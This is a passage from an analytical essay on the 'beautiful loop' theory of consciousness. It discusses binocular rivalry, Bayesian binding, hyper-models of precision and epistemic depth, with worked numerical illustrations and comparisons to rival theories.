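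Their answer to the selection problem is that no hypothesis has both a high prior and a high likelihood. Suppose (the numbers are an illustration) that the face and the house each have a likelihood of 0.1, because each leaves half the input unexplained, and that a blended "house-face" has a likelihood of 0.9. The blend has a tiny prior, since our two eyes look at the same place and we have learned to expect one object there at a time:

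face: 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

house: 0.449 × 0.1 = 0.0449

house-face: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

The posteriors are about 0.55, 0.45 and 0.01. If one eye saw a face without a mouth and the other saw a mouth, the combination would have a high prior, so the pictures should fuse. Pictures that are more consistent with each other do tend to fuse.

But a viewer whose posterior for the face is 0.55 sees a face, and nothing in her experience corresponds to the other 0.45. The man in the train likewise saw one definite scene while his probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7. Bayes' rule doesn't remove the mixture. To remove it, Hohwy and colleagues propose that hypotheses at the same level inhibit one another, so that only the current best one sends predictions down. They also assume, openly, that a percept corresponds to a prediction. If that assumption is right, experience is definite because only one set of predictions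 is sent down at a time.

Perception alternates between the face and the house because the winning hypothesis explains only part of the input. While the face hypothesis is winning, the signal from the house keeps arriving as prediction error. Hohwy and colleagues compare the brain's state to a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where height represents free energy. The brain has learned that the world changes, so any fixed hypothesis becomes less probable over time and its valley gets shallower, which makes it easier for the ball to leave. Random noise can also knock the ball over the ridge into the other valley.

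Binocular rivalry could be a competition between the eyes or between interpretations of what they see. In 1928 Díaz-Caneja showed each eye half of one picture and half of another, and viewers could see the two whole pictures alternate, which required combining halves from both eyes. In a 1996 experiment, a single picture could dominate for several seconds even though the pictures flickered and rapidly swapped eyes. Both results favour competition between interpretations. However, Randolph Blake and his colleagues let one picture become dominant and then swapped the two, and the hidden picture appeared once it was in the dominant eye, which suggests that the eyes compete. Hohwy and colleagues argue that a hierarchy can accommodate all of these results because competition happens at several levels. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute.

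If winning inferences have to cohere with the whole reality model, the other senses should influence rivalry too. *Suppressed visual looming stimuli are not integrated with auditory looming signals* reviews experiments in which sounds, touch and smells affected which picture people saw. A matching sound mostly prolongs the picture that is already visible, and there is less evidence that a matching signal brings out the hidden one. So coherence seems to help an inference stay in the model more than it helps a new one enter.

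### What "long-term uncertainty" means

In Laukkonen and colleagues' theory, an inference wins only if it reduces uncertainty over the long run. The long run matters in binocular rivalry because the face hypothesis accounts for part of the present input, but the longer it holds, the less the viewer knows about whatever else is there.

Active inference measures this with expected free energy, the sum of risk and ambiguity minus novelty. Whyte and colleagues define the terms for a plan π, which, written out, gives

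G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C)] + E[H[p(o | s)]] − E[KL[q(A | o, s, π) ‖ q(A)]]

Here C encodes the system's preferences, H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and A is the system's own mapping from states to observations. For each plan, the system adds up G over the future time steps it plans for, and it gives plans with lower totals higher probability. "Long-term" can then refer to how many time steps the sum covers.

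However, G scores plans, while binding is supposed to select interpretations. A rivalry model by Thomas Parr and his colleagues, which Whyte and colleagues describe, could connect the two by treating attention as an action. Attending to the face makes signals from the face precise and those from the house imprecise. Beliefs about the house then drift towards complete uncertainty, until switching attention to the house is expected to reveal more than keeping it on the face.

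Suppose, for example, that the viewer is 95% sure the face is still there, while her belief in the house has drifted to 60%. Attending to a picture gives her a signal that is right 90% of the time, and ignoring it gives her nothing useful. If she has no preferences about what she sees and nothing to learn about her own model, a plan's G is lower by exactly the information she expects to gain from it. Attending to the face for another moment would give her 0.12 bits, and switching to the house would give her 0.51 bits. The rule that turns G into probabilities then makes her about 57% likely to switch.

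The model accounts for several findings that are hard to explain if rivalry is only due to neurons tiring. Rivalry slows when people have a distracting task, because their signals are less precise and they need longer with each picture. A reward for one picture makes people see it more, because seeing it lowers risk. The model also reproduces Levelt's laws, which describe how contrast affects the time each picture stays visible. But attention can't fully explain binding. Whyte and colleagues cite evidence that people can attend to things that remain unconscious and can experience some things with hardly any attention. Expected free energy explains what the system samples next, but something else has to explain which results join the reality model.

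### The comparison with global workspace theory

Global workspace theory already included a competition for consciousness. To explain it, Chandaria and colleagues compare the mind to a theatre, as Bernard Baars did. Specialised modules for vision, hearing, memory and so on work in parallel in the dark. A piece of information becomes conscious if it wins a competition for the small lit stage, from which it is broadcast to every module.

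Like workspace theory, the beautiful loop theory involves unconscious parallel processing, competition and limited space for the winners. Laukkonen acknowledges a "resonance" between the two and hopes to use experimental tools that workspace researchers have developed. Active inference can also reproduce the brain activity that workspace theory emphasises. Whyte and colleagues describe a two-level model in which a precise signal causes a sudden surge at the upper level, like the frontal "ignition" seen in people who report a stimulus. The model also produces something like the P3b, a late brain wave.

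The newer theory adds the condition that a content must cohere with the rest of the reality model. Unexpected things can still enter, as a lion that actually walked into the hallway would, but the evidence has to be strong enough to justify revising the rest of the model, as the gap of 8 was in the flash example. More distinctively, a content can change to fit, as when the sound that registered at 2 enters at 0.77. In the theatre image, modules prepare a content and the stage makes it available, whereas in Bayesian binding the rest of the model helps to determine what the content is. A workspace theorist could add a similar rule, with conflicts between modules' outputs resolved before anything reaches the stage, so this is a difference of emphasis more than a contradiction.

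The two-level model predicted a smaller P3b when people correctly expected a clearly visible stimulus, and an independent group confirmed this. Content that fits the current model seems to need less of this late surge. When people watch without having to report anything, the P3b disappears and frontal activity weakens or vanishes, although later recordings in monkeys showed that frontal neurons still carry information about what the animal sees. A strong surge may therefore reflect preparing a report more than seeing. This is a bigger problem for theories that treat the surge as the mark of consciousness than for the beautiful loop theory, which doesn't depend on it.

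Binding might also happen without a global contest. According to recurrent processing theory, local feedback from higher to lower visual areas is enough to join colour, shape and motion into a conscious whole. If that is right, the red ball doesn't have to be part of a model of world, body and self before the woman experiences it.

### Can a brain bind what the person doesn't see?

Evidence that brains integrate complex information without awareness would seem to count against Laukkonen's claim that binding makes an inference conscious.

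Much of this research uses continuous flash suppression, in which an experimenter shows a picture to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other. The patterns can hide the picture for many seconds, and experimenters often measure how long it takes to become visible. *On the use of continuous flash suppression* (Yang, Brascamp and colleagues, 2014) described an emerging view that the brain processes hidden pictures extensively, including their meaning, but also warned of drawbacks in how many experimenters used the technique.

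A decade later that view looks much weaker. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported that scenes containing an out-of-place object reached awareness faster than ordinary scenes, which implied that the brain had related the object to its background unconsciously. Moors and colleagues (2016), in *Scene Integration Without Awareness*, found no convincing evidence of this effect in three experiments. Mudrik's own group later failed to replicate a related finding. Another well-known study, from 2012, reported that people could follow invisible instructions to do arithmetic. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules*, did not find this effect in two highly powered experiments.

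Other studies support this. Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Inferring the direction of implied motion depends on visual awareness*, tested whether people infer a direction of movement from a still picture they can't see, and concluded that they must be aware of the picture to do so. Tal, Sar-Shalom and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness is needed for contextual effects in ambiguous object recognition*, reached a similar conclusion about using context to recognize ambiguous objects.

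Some effects have replicated. According to Rabagliati et al. (2020), in *Unconscious Sound Symbolism*, both an original study and a replication found that a hidden word and shape stay hidden for longer when the word's sound doesn't suit the shape. Effects of the meanings of words and phrases consistently failed to replicate. The evidence is mixed on the Kanizsa triangle, where three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) cite experiments in which people had to be aware of the discs to see the triangle, and another in which the triangle reached awareness faster than discs that didn't line up.

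Both the successes and the failures are hard to interpret. People who say they saw nothing may have seen something faintly and been reluctant to say so. *Continuous flash suppression and monocular pattern masking impact subjective awareness similarly* (Knotts, Lau and Peters, 2018) describes an earlier experiment that controlled for this reluctance and found no evidence that normal observers could identify a target better than chance without knowing that they could. A failure to find integration, meanwhile, might be caused by the flashes, since some researchers think that flash suppression breaks the picture into fragments early on. *Integration despite fractionation* disputes this and defends the positive results.

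The failed replications don't clearly support the beautiful loop theory either. If only coherent inferences enter the reality model, something apparently has to compare them with the model first, and that comparison is already a form of integration without awareness. The theory could avoid this problem if inference and model settle together, as the belief and the errors did in the three-node circuit, with no separate check beforehand. Or it could allow for some unconscious integration that is only local. A hidden word and a hidden shape might affect each other without either joining the model of world, body and self.

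The second reply is better because the theory already needs it for the forward models that steer a reaching hand. It also fits the direction of the surviving effect, in which matching pairs emerge sooner. In the original scene effect, the incongruous pictures emerged first, and researchers took both effects as signs of unconscious integration. The reply still lacks a way to tell, without asking people what they experienced, whether an inference has been bound locally or into the whole.

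### Experiences that don't add up

The opposite test is to look for experiences that are conscious but incoherent. The Penrose triangle, for example, is a drawing of three solid bars that meet at right angles. Each corner looks ordinary, but the first bar is in front of the second, the second in front of the third, and the third in front of the first. No ordinary object with straight bars could be arranged this way, but people still see the triangle clearly.

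In rivalry, too, people can see a mixture, because the change from face to house is often patchy. Hohwy and colleagues reply that a local inference, to a nose for example, can be good at a low level, but its probability falls once the wider context makes it the nose of a house. The mixture is unstable and soon passes. This answer works well for rivalry but not for the Penrose triangle, which people can look at for as long as they like.

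A better reply for the triangle is that the viewer's reality model contains a flat drawing with three corners that each suggest depth, rather than an impossible object. That explains why nobody tries to pick the triangle up, but it doesn't fully explain the experience, because the bars still look solid after the viewer has understood the trick. The waterfall illusion is harder to explain this way. After someone has stared at a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards without seeming to get any higher. This illusion doesn't depend on a drawing, and the motion and the position both seem to belong to the same rock.

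Laukkonen and his co-authors could say that the brain estimates motion and position separately, and that binding attaches both estimates to one rock in one scene without making them agree. The man in the train was different, because his joint model ruled out both trains moving at once. If binding makes estimates agree in some cases and only places them in the same scene in others, the theory needs a rule for when each applies. If binding required only a shared scene, the theory would fit the triangle, the rocks and Hobson's dream of the shootings, but it would rule out very little. The clearest counterexample left would be someone who experienced two scenes at once that were unrelated in space or time.

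## What is epistemic depth, and how could a hyper-model track precision?

According to the beautiful loop theory, a system could have a well-bound reality model, with a world, a body and a self in one scene, and still not be aware, because nothing in the system would register the scene. Epistemic depth is supposed to supply what is missing. One version of the abstract by Laukkonen and colleagues defines it as "reflexive sharing of the world model throughout the system", and another as "recurrent sharing of the Bayesian beliefs". These aren't quite the same, because the world model is the finished product of inference, whereas any posterior in any layer is a Bayesian belief, and the layers of a brain exchange those all the time, with or without awareness.

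Depth also comes in degrees. In *Awareness of being*, Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026) take it to mean both how clear or intense the knowing is and how far a system recursively models its own capacity to know. These could vary separately, since a system might model its own knowing in great detail but with little clarity. Chandaria and colleagues write that awareness may need "sufficient" global recursion but give no threshold.

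### Three kinds of loop

Here, "loop" can mean ordinary feedback between layers, the finished reality model returning as an input, or a global model of how much to trust each layer.

In the room example, ordinary feedback occurred when errors from below made an upper layer switch to "the heating is on" and send down a new prediction. Recurrent processing theory holds that such local feedback is enough for experience. But Chandaria and colleagues note that it occurs throughout the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. The forward models that steer a reaching hand also use it. If epistemic depth were only ordinary feedback, every system that performs hierarchical active inference would have it, and the third condition would add nothing.

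In the loop Laukkonen describes, inference produces a reality model, which then becomes an input to the layers that produced it. Chandaria and colleagues compare this to hearing one's own voice, or to microphone feedback.

Microphone feedback builds to a howl, and a careless version of this loop would amplify confidence in a similar way. The following illustration is not from the paper. The woman in the room ended with a belief of 24.8 degrees and a precision of 1.25. Suppose the belief returns to her and she treats it as a fresh, independent reading. Her estimate stays at 24.8, but the two precisions add, so her precision doubles to 2.5. After ten trips round the loop her precision is 1,280, and she is sure of the temperature to within a few hundredths of a degree even though she has looked at the thermometer only once.

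So the returning model can't count as more evidence about the room. The system has to treat it as data about what it currently believes and how firmly, which requires a further model that explains those beliefs.

Systems also fairly often use their own output as input. A large language model generates a small piece of text, then uses that piece as input to generate the next one. Chandaria and colleagues call this "a very shallow form of iteration" and contrast it with processing in which many levels constrain one another at the same time.

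The hyper-model is the theory's formal proposal for the further model. It is a global model that predicts and sets the precision of every layer. Laukkonen and colleagues say that its "latent states (or parameters)" encode and control the structure and weighting of the whole hierarchy. A system re-infers a latent state as the data change, but a parameter may change slowly or not at all. Because a fixed parameter could control every layer without tracking anything, the theory needs something that the system keeps re-estimating.

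Laukkonen presents the hyper-model as a way of formalising the returning reality model, since it lets the system "track its own model of reality". But the reality model of the man in the train contains a platform, a body and another train, while a hyper-model might only record how reliable each layer is. A newspaper editor can similarly know how far to trust each reporter without knowing any of the news. If only the hyper-model circulates, the system shares a summary of its confidence without the contents of its reality model.

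### Field-evidencing and the self

In self-evidencing, a system gathers evidence for its own model. Field-evidencing extends this to the epistemic field. When the reality model is fed back into the system, it becomes one more thing to predict, and each successful prediction confirms that the reality model exists and is known.

The nearest thing to a worked-out picture of this comes from a preprint on meditation, *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (Sandved-Smith, 2025). It deals with the bare awareness, with few or none of the usual contents, that some experienced meditators report. Sandved-Smith imagines a predictive loop in which the query "Aware?" repeatedly gets the answer "Aware". The prediction almost never fails, because the space in which experiences occur is present in every experience. An agent that attends mainly to this space could therefore reach very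 low free energy.

If only an aware system can run the check, the result can only point one way, and the system learns nothing it could have been wrong about. If an unaware system can run it too, the result isn't evidence of awareness. Free energy is low whenever the observation was expected, whatever the alternatives, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Field-evidencing is best understood as a steady, nearly error-free signal rather than a discovery the system makes about itself.

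Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish epistemic depth from self-consciousness by saying that the world model knows itself "non-locally". The man is one item in his reality model, with a seat, a destination and a view of the other train. Self-consciousness is about that item and its relations to the rest, while epistemic depth is about the whole scene being present, the platform as much as the man.

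This separation allows for awareness without the sense that anyone is having it, which some meditators report. Sandved-Smith's preprint quotes several of them from Metzinger's collection of reports. He hypothesizes that an agent observing its own parameters will find that they change in ways it didn't predict. It can give these errors a simple explanation, an unspecified cause inside itself, and he suggests that the first-person perspective comes from this explanation. As the agent learns to predict its own parameters, the errors disappear and it no longer needs the explanation. He thinks the first-person perspective can then stay absent even during everyday tasks such as booking a dentist's appointment.

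If he is right, the sense of being a self comes from *poor* self-modelling, and greater epistemic depth can weaken that sense. That would be a reason to distinguish epistemic depth from self-consciousness. But the hypothesis rests on the reports of highly trained people, and a system that represents "an internal cause" more faintly than before may still represent itself.

### A hyper-model in three layers

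This small model is an illustration and doesn't come from the authors. It has three layers, each of which produces a prediction error. A single global state sets how large the errors in all three layers tend to be. In the "quiet" state, every layer's errors have a variance of 1, so their precision is 1. In the "noisy" state, the variance is 4 and the precision is 0.25. Before any errors arrive, the two states are equally likely, so every layer's expected precision is 0.625, the average of 1 and 0.25.

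If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent once the state is given, the probability of an error e under variance v, leaving out a constant, is

exp(−e² ÷ 2v) ÷ √v

Now suppose the squared errors are 5 in the bottom layer, 3 in the middle and 4 at the top, which add up to 12. Multiplying the probabilities for the three layers gives

quiet: exp(−12 ÷ 2) ÷ 1 = 0.0025

noisy: exp(−12 ÷ 8) ÷ 8 = 0.0279

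The posterior probability of the noisy state is 0.0279 ÷ 0.0304, or about 0.92. The expected precision in every layer is then 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.25, or about 0.31, half its previous value.

No layer could have reached this conclusion alone:

| Errors used | Squared error | Probability of the noisy state | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom layer only | 5 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Middle layer only | 3 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
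| Top layer only | 4 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| All three layers | 12 in total | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The middle layer's own error is weak evidence of noise. A global state lowers the layer's precision much further because it reflects errors elsewhere in the hierarchy that the layer never received. A hyper-model is global in this sense.

A hyper-model that scales the precision of every layer by the same factor changes how sure the system is, but it changes what the system believes only where those layers meet something with a fixed weight, such as a prior that the hyper-model doesn't control. A belief in the middle of a hierarchy settles where the pull from below balances the pull from above. In the circuit with the good thermometer, those pulls had precisions of 1 and 0.25, and the belief settled at 24.8. Dividing both precisions by four leaves the belief at 24.8, but it settles more slowly and with a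 quarter of the confidence.

To change beliefs throughout the hierarchy, the global state has to specify a pattern of precision across the layers. Suppose the senses are reliable in one state, with variances of 1, 2 and 4 from bottom to top, and the order is reversed in the other. Given the same three errors, the second state now has a probability of only 0.59. Expected precision, which started at 0.625 in both the bottom and top layers, falls to 0.56 in the bottom layer and rises to 0.69 in the top one, so the system relies slightly more on its own expectations. The authors' phrase about "weighting rules" for all layers suggests that they want patterns like this one rather than a single adjustment applied to every layer.

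The loop closes when the new precisions change the beliefs, which changes the errors and then the inferred state. In the room, for example, the woman's prior of 20 degrees has a fixed precision of 0.25. If she gives the reading of 26 a precision of 1, her belief ends up 1.2 degrees short of the reading, but if she gives it only 0.31, her belief ends up 2.7 degrees short. The lower precision leaves a larger error, which seems to justify lowering the precision further. A hyper-model that used only the size of the errors could therefore get stuck at a low precision.

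### Earlier models of the same kind

A model of meditation and attention anticipated part of the hyper-model. In *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (2021), Sandved-Smith, Hesp, Friston and colleagues formally modelled meta-awareness. This is the capacity to notice explicitly what one is currently conscious of, for example that one stopped following the page a minute ago. Their model has what they call parametric depth, meaning that a lower level infers the state of the world, and a higher level takes one of the lower level's parameters, its sensory precision, as an observation and draws conclusions from it. The agent can therefore form beliefs about its beliefs and act on them by raising or lowering the precision, which they call a mental action.

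In this model, meta-awareness is the precision of the higher level's observations, which depends on a third level that represents the agent's state of meta-awareness. A made-up example shows why this definition makes sense. The prior probability that a reader's attention has wandered is 0.2. Her brain registers that her sensory precision is low, which suggests wandering. If her meta-awareness is high, this signal is right 90% of the time, so the probability of wandering rises to 0.69 and she goes back to the page. If her meta-awareness is low and the signal is right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to just 0.27, and she carries on daydreaming without noticing.

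In their simulations, higher meta-awareness shortened the periods in which the agent was distracted and unaware of it. *Metacognitive Feelings*, a paper on how people sense the state of their own thinking, describes a simulation of this kind, offered as a proof of concept, that reproduced the cycles of focus and wandering familiar from meditation. Sandved-Smith and colleagues left fitting their model to behaviour and brain data for later.

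The 2021 model observes the precision of one kind of mapping. Sandved-Smith's later preprint adds several other precisions, including those of the agent's preferences and of its expectations about how the world will change. He explicitly connects the result with the "beautiful loop". But the extended model differs in structure from the one the theory describes, because each level observes the one below, whereas the hyper-model covers all the layers at once.

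Another similar system in machine learning is the hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of a second network and so determines how the second processes its data. It resembles the control half of a hyper-model, but an ordinary hypernetwork can set these weights without receiving the second network's errors while it runs or representing how reliable that network is.

*Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* comes closer to showing how a system could track precision. In its network, a single number called the meta-prior sets how much weight expectations get relative to input. The network learned to produce four cyclic patterns, then received one of them as a target. When its average error over a recent stretch came close to a lower threshold, the meta-prior tended to jump to a high value, and the network relied more on its expectations. When the error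 came close to an upper threshold, the meta-prior tended to drop, and the network followed its input again.

Large errors make this network attend more to its input, the opposite of the three-layer example, where they made the system give its errors less weight. Both responses are reasonable, because a large error can mean that the signal is noisy or that the prediction is wrong. Errors of +2, −2 and +2 suggest noise, and errors of +2, +2 and +2 suggest a bad prediction, but their squares are identical. A usable hyper-model would have to tell these cases apart, perhaps by tracking the sequence of errors.

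### The "Awareness of being" model

Idei and colleagues published the model closest to the theory in September 2026. They simulated a creature that moves around a square looking for food. It senses its position, a cue to the food's location, and its own energy, and these senses get noisier when its energy is too low or too high. They trained ten neural networks on the creature's experiences. Each network has separate modules for the three senses, a module that associates them, and modules that represent the body's overall condition.

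The networks also have a meta-prior, W, which enters the free energy like this:

F = −accuracy + W × complexity

The complexity term is a sum over all the modules, and W also applies to the network's predictions about the future. One number therefore sets how strongly the creature's existing beliefs count across all modules, from the recent past to the imagined future. In the thermometer example, this would mean multiplying the weight of the woman's prior by W. She would believe the room is at 24.8 degrees if W is 1, about 25.9 (almost the reading itself) if W is 0.1, and 21.7 if W is 10.

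To simulate meditation, Idei and colleagues held the energy signal at a calm, constant value and switched off the errors from the other senses, which allowed imagined movement. They ran each network with seven values of W between 0.1 and 10. With a high W, the networks sometimes drifted into a "doing mode", in which their estimates of the body's state were wrong and they generated imagined movement. With a low W, they followed the present bodily signal more closely, a state that Idei and colleagues call "deep-being" and compare to mindfulness.

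The evidence is stronger for the first half of this claim. High values of W clearly reduced the time spent at rest compared with the baseline, while low values increased it only slightly, a difference that was not statistically significant. Free energy fell significantly at low values, but W multiplies part of the formula for free energy, so some of that fall may follow directly from lowering W.

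W is global, but the experimenters set it by hand, which is an obvious gap in a model of the hyper-model. The networks learn the precision of individual signals, but they don't learn what W should be. Idei and colleagues interpret W as attention to the current mode of thinking, and suggest that epistemic depth might require a further level that attends to W. They didn't build that level, and they call the connection with the beautiful loop theory speculative. Their model shows that one global number can reorganise a whole system's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a system that models its own knowing is aware.

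### The missing simulation

There appears to be no published simulation of the full theory. Sandved-Smith's preprint sets out the structure of his model and which parameters should be high or low, but leaves the simulation for later. A simulation of the beautiful loop would need a reality model that includes a body and a self, a competition to enter that model, and a hyper-model that the system infers from its own errors and uses to change the competition. A useful test would be to remove each part in turn and see what the rest could still do.

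The lack of a simulation matters for the reason given in *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness*, which recommended working models for such accounts four years before the theory appeared. The models available in 2021 were promising but preliminary, and they needed testing against new neural data as well as the findings they had been built to reproduce. The paper also set the harder goal of extending such models to the many things a theory of consciousness should explain, above all what experience is like.

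The case for a working model is even stronger with the hyper-model, because a verbal description can leave open choices that change how the system behaves. The hyper-model could be a state or a parameter. It could scale every layer together or set a pattern across them, and it could respond to large errors by giving sensory input more weight or less. All of these versions fit the description "a global model of precision".

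The minimal theory of Whyte and colleagues, by contrast, rests on simulations, and they extended one of the models to connect it to research on global states of consciousness. A reasonable reply may be that the beautiful loop paper proposes the framework and that the models will follow. Until they do, nobody can be sure that the three conditions work together as described.

### What sets the hyper-model's own precision?

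If every layer needs something to set its precision, the hyper-model does too, but nothing set it in the three-layer example. The equal starting odds were simply assumed. If the noisy state had started with a probability of 0.1, the same errors would have raised that probability to only 0.56, and the expected precision would have been 0.58 instead of 0.31. The hyper-model's output therefore depends heavily on the assumed starting odds.

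One could add a level that learns this assumption, then another above that, which threatens an infinite regress. Sandved-Smith's preprint argues that each added level tracks slower changes in the level below and has less to learn from them, while making the model more complex. Soon the added complexity outweighs the benefit, and a system that minimises free energy will stop adding levels.

The three errors provide weaker evidence at each higher level. They favour the noisy state over the quiet one by about 11 to 1. One level up, the question might be whether noise is present in this place half the time or only a tenth of the time, and the same errors favour the first answer by about 3 to 1. At the next level, the question might be whether half of all places are of the noisier kind or only a tenth of them, and the errors favour the first answer by 1.7 to 1. A lifetime of errors would provide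 more evidence for the upper levels, but their estimates would still improve slowly, and at some point evolution or early development can just fix a value.

This deals with the regress as an engineering problem. Chandaria and colleagues describe another regress as an objection to higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the system has a further thought about being in that state. If the further thought must also be conscious, it needs a thought about it, and so on without end. If it need not be conscious, it is hard to see how it could make another state conscious. The hyper-model raises a similar question. Its top level is not itself modelled, so either the system knows things through a level that is not itself known, or the levels never end.

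In the beautiful loop theory, the reality model feeds back into the same layers that made it, so the knower and the known are one system, with no separate observer. Its defenders can therefore reply, as higher-order theorists cannot, that it may make no sense to ask for a level above the model. Sandved-Smith's preprint expresses this mathematically with a single probability distribution that contains the beliefs from all the levels, including beliefs about how other beliefs form, and the agent experiences them all together.

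The circle explains better than the joint probability distribution why beliefs belong to a single experience. Anyone can write down a joint distribution for unrelated beliefs, even those of two different people, so its existence doesn't show that the beliefs are part of one experience. Influence between the levels is what matters, and a loop would ensure it. But the explanation then depends on the returning reality model, the part of the theory with the least mathematics, rather than on the hyper-model as a top level.

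The preprint also notes that an agent changes its own parameters when it learns about them, so its self-representation is always slightly incomplete. The claim that the world model "contains the knowledge that it exists" must therefore mean that it contains some representation of itself, not a copy.

### Why should tracking reliability amount to knowing?

The three-layer hyper-model fits in a few lines of arithmetic. It infers something about all the layers and adjusts them, but it seems a stretch to say that it knows anything, let alone that it knows that it knows. (Simple devices that estimate their own reliability raise the same doubt.)

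Part of the doubt is about what the global state represents. A woman walking down a street on a cold morning might see everything blurred, and have large visual errors, because there is fog or because her glasses have steamed up. The errors and the best precision to assign could be the same in both cases, but only the second explanation is about her own seeing. "Noisy" in the three-layer example could equally well describe the weather, and then the hyper-model would be one more model of the world.

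Parametric depth helps here. If the woman wipes her glasses and the blur goes, the cause was her glasses rather than the scene. A system that can alter its own precisions and observe the result can learn the same distinction. Its higher level then represents part of how the system itself perceives. Chandaria and colleagues set a similar standard for what they call meta-modelling. They say that a system would need an internal representation of its modelling process, and would need to use that representation in its computation, so a language model's ability to write about its own architecture isn't enough. A hyper-model that sets precisions would meet the second requirement by design.

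Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, give a further reason to connect precision with knowing. Building on Metzinger's idea of transparency, they propose that introspective attention works by deploying precision, and that this can make a representation "opaque", meaning that the person notices it as a representation. Similarly, when the glasses steam up, she notices that she is seeing the street through something, which she didn't notice while they were clear. If this proposal is right, a system that tracks its precisions has what it needs to represent its perception as perception.

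This would make the hyper-model a plausible mechanism for a kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't yet explain awareness. Attention schema theory, a rival theory developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention in order to control it. Active inference treats attention as the adjustment of precision, so a hyper-model that tracks precision everywhere is very close to an attention schema. But supporters of Graziano's theory conclude that the schema makes people *believe* they have an inner feel, and that this feel is an illusion the model creates. Laukkonen and his co-authors conclude instead that the knowing is real and is awareness itself, and the mechanism alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

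Laukkonen argues from experience. On a strong psychedelic, a person's whole model of reality can change radically, yet she still witnesses the change. He infers that consciousness involves a global parameter that tracks the model without being tied to any of its contents. This is a reason to look for such a parameter in people who are aware, but it doesn't show that the parameter makes them aware, because a person who remembers the change must have been aware throughout, whatever made her aware.

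Sandved-Smith's preprint explicitly assumes that the beliefs in a model can stand for experience, and describes its claims as "pragmatic rather than metaphysical". The beautiful loop theory needs a stronger claim because it offers epistemic depth as a condition for awareness. It could add the premise that a system's use of a global model of its own knowing is identical to awareness, as water is identical to H2O, but the hyper-model's mathematics doesn't supply that premise.

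## Which of the three conditions does the explanatory work?

A theory of awareness can set out to explain several different things, and it is easy to credit it with one explanation when it has really given another. The man in the train, who has just realised that the other train is the one moving, raises at least four questions:

| Question | What needs explaining in his case | Where the theory looks for an answer |
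|---|---|---|
| Why does experience have this form? | He experiences a platform, a train and a body in one scene, although his senses deliver scattered signals | Reality model |
| Why is this content conscious and that one not? | He sees the other train move but is unaware that his pupils are widening | Bayesian binding |
| Why is he aware at all? | There is something it is like to be him, and presumably nothing it is like to be the ticket machine | Epistemic depth |
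| What does awareness do? | He may be capable of something that an unaware system couldn't manage | Hyper-model, tentatively |

The right-hand column follows the way Laukkonen presents the theory. For example, he introduces the loop only after explaining why much of what the brain does stays out of experience. The last row isn't one of the conditions, and it rests on what he calls a "hunch".

In 2021, Rorot similarly sorted nine Bayesian theories of consciousness by whether they address access, phenomenal experience, function or origins. He observed that the theories are not entirely in competition, because they deal with different aspects of experience. The same could be true of the conditions within a single theory, each of which might explain one aspect well and contribute little to explaining the others.

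"Why is he aware at all?" can mean two things. The first is what distinguishes the man from the ticket machine, or from himself under a general anaesthetic. A mechanism could answer that if aware systems had it and unaware ones lacked it. The second is why any mechanism should come with experience, which is the hard problem. Epistemic depth is an attempt to answer the first question.

### Two statements about what makes something conscious

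Laukkonen says in his interview that things become conscious when they win the inferential competition and cohere with the current reality model. The abstract of the 2025 article, reposted in Meetup's *Paper Discussion*, similarly describes Bayesian binding as "a selection for consciousness". But in their September 2026 report, Chandaria and colleagues give the loop this explanatory role, writing that under the theory awareness may be "turned on" by sufficient global recursion of the world model. The caption to their diagram states that phenomenal consciousness requires such recursion.

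Suppose a system has a unified reality model and a working competition between explanations, but no loop. It hears a creak, and "the lodger" beats "the pipes" and joins the model. The lodger's footstep would then be conscious by the interview's criterion, but nothing in the system would be conscious by the report's criterion, however many explanations won.

Distinguishing what makes a system conscious from what makes a particular content conscious might reconcile the two. Laukkonen's statement could be true of a system whose loop is already running, where a content becomes conscious by winning and cohering, just as tuning to a station makes it audible if the radio is on. In a system without a loop, winning would not make a content conscious. His remark that the running reality model simply is conscious experience, which made the first condition look circular, would then also apply only to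 systems with a loop.

The interview doesn't quite fit this reading. After describing the competition, Laukkonen says that they now have "this threshold for consciousness", and only then asks how we know that we know. The loop there seems to add a further quality to contents that are already conscious. Still, he was speaking informally. Chandaria and colleagues, for their part, were summarising the theory as one proposal among many, in a report whose authors don't all share every view in it. A strong argument for the radio reading is that it makes all three conditions necessary. If contents were conscious before the loop returned them, a system could be aware without epistemic depth.

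The comparison with a radio fails in one respect, because the loop carries the contents themselves, while a power switch has nothing to do with any particular station. Chandaria and colleagues write that the system has to share its world model with itself so that the model is both generated and *known*. This suggests that a content becomes conscious when the loop returns it to the system.

The two versions have different implications for a very brief sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the reality model takes a tenth of a second to go round the loop, and that a faint click wins the competition to enter the model but drops out after half that time. If the loop only has to be running, the listener is briefly conscious of the click. If each content has to return through the loop, she is never conscious of it. The authors don't make clear which version they intend. In the first, the roles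 stay separate, with binding determining which contents are conscious and recursion determining whether the system is conscious. In the second, binding only selects candidates, and the loop also helps determine which of them become conscious.

### How the conditions depend on one another

The loop needs content to feed back into the system. If the man in the train had separate models of his body and of the scene, the system would come to know two sets of beliefs but not the single scene he experiences. So epistemic depth, in the theory's sense, presupposes a reality model and the binding that unifies it.

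There is also a dependence in the other direction, because the hyper-model sets the precisions that help to decide the competition. The woman who saw a flash at 0 and heard a sound at 8 gave a probability of only 0.01 to their having one cause. Her hearing had a variance of 4. Suppose that a hyper-model decides the room is full of echoes and cuts the precision of hearing to a sixteenth, which raises the variance to 64. (This is again an illustration.) With the same flash and the same sound, the formulas now give:

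one cause: 0.0075

two causes: 0.0064

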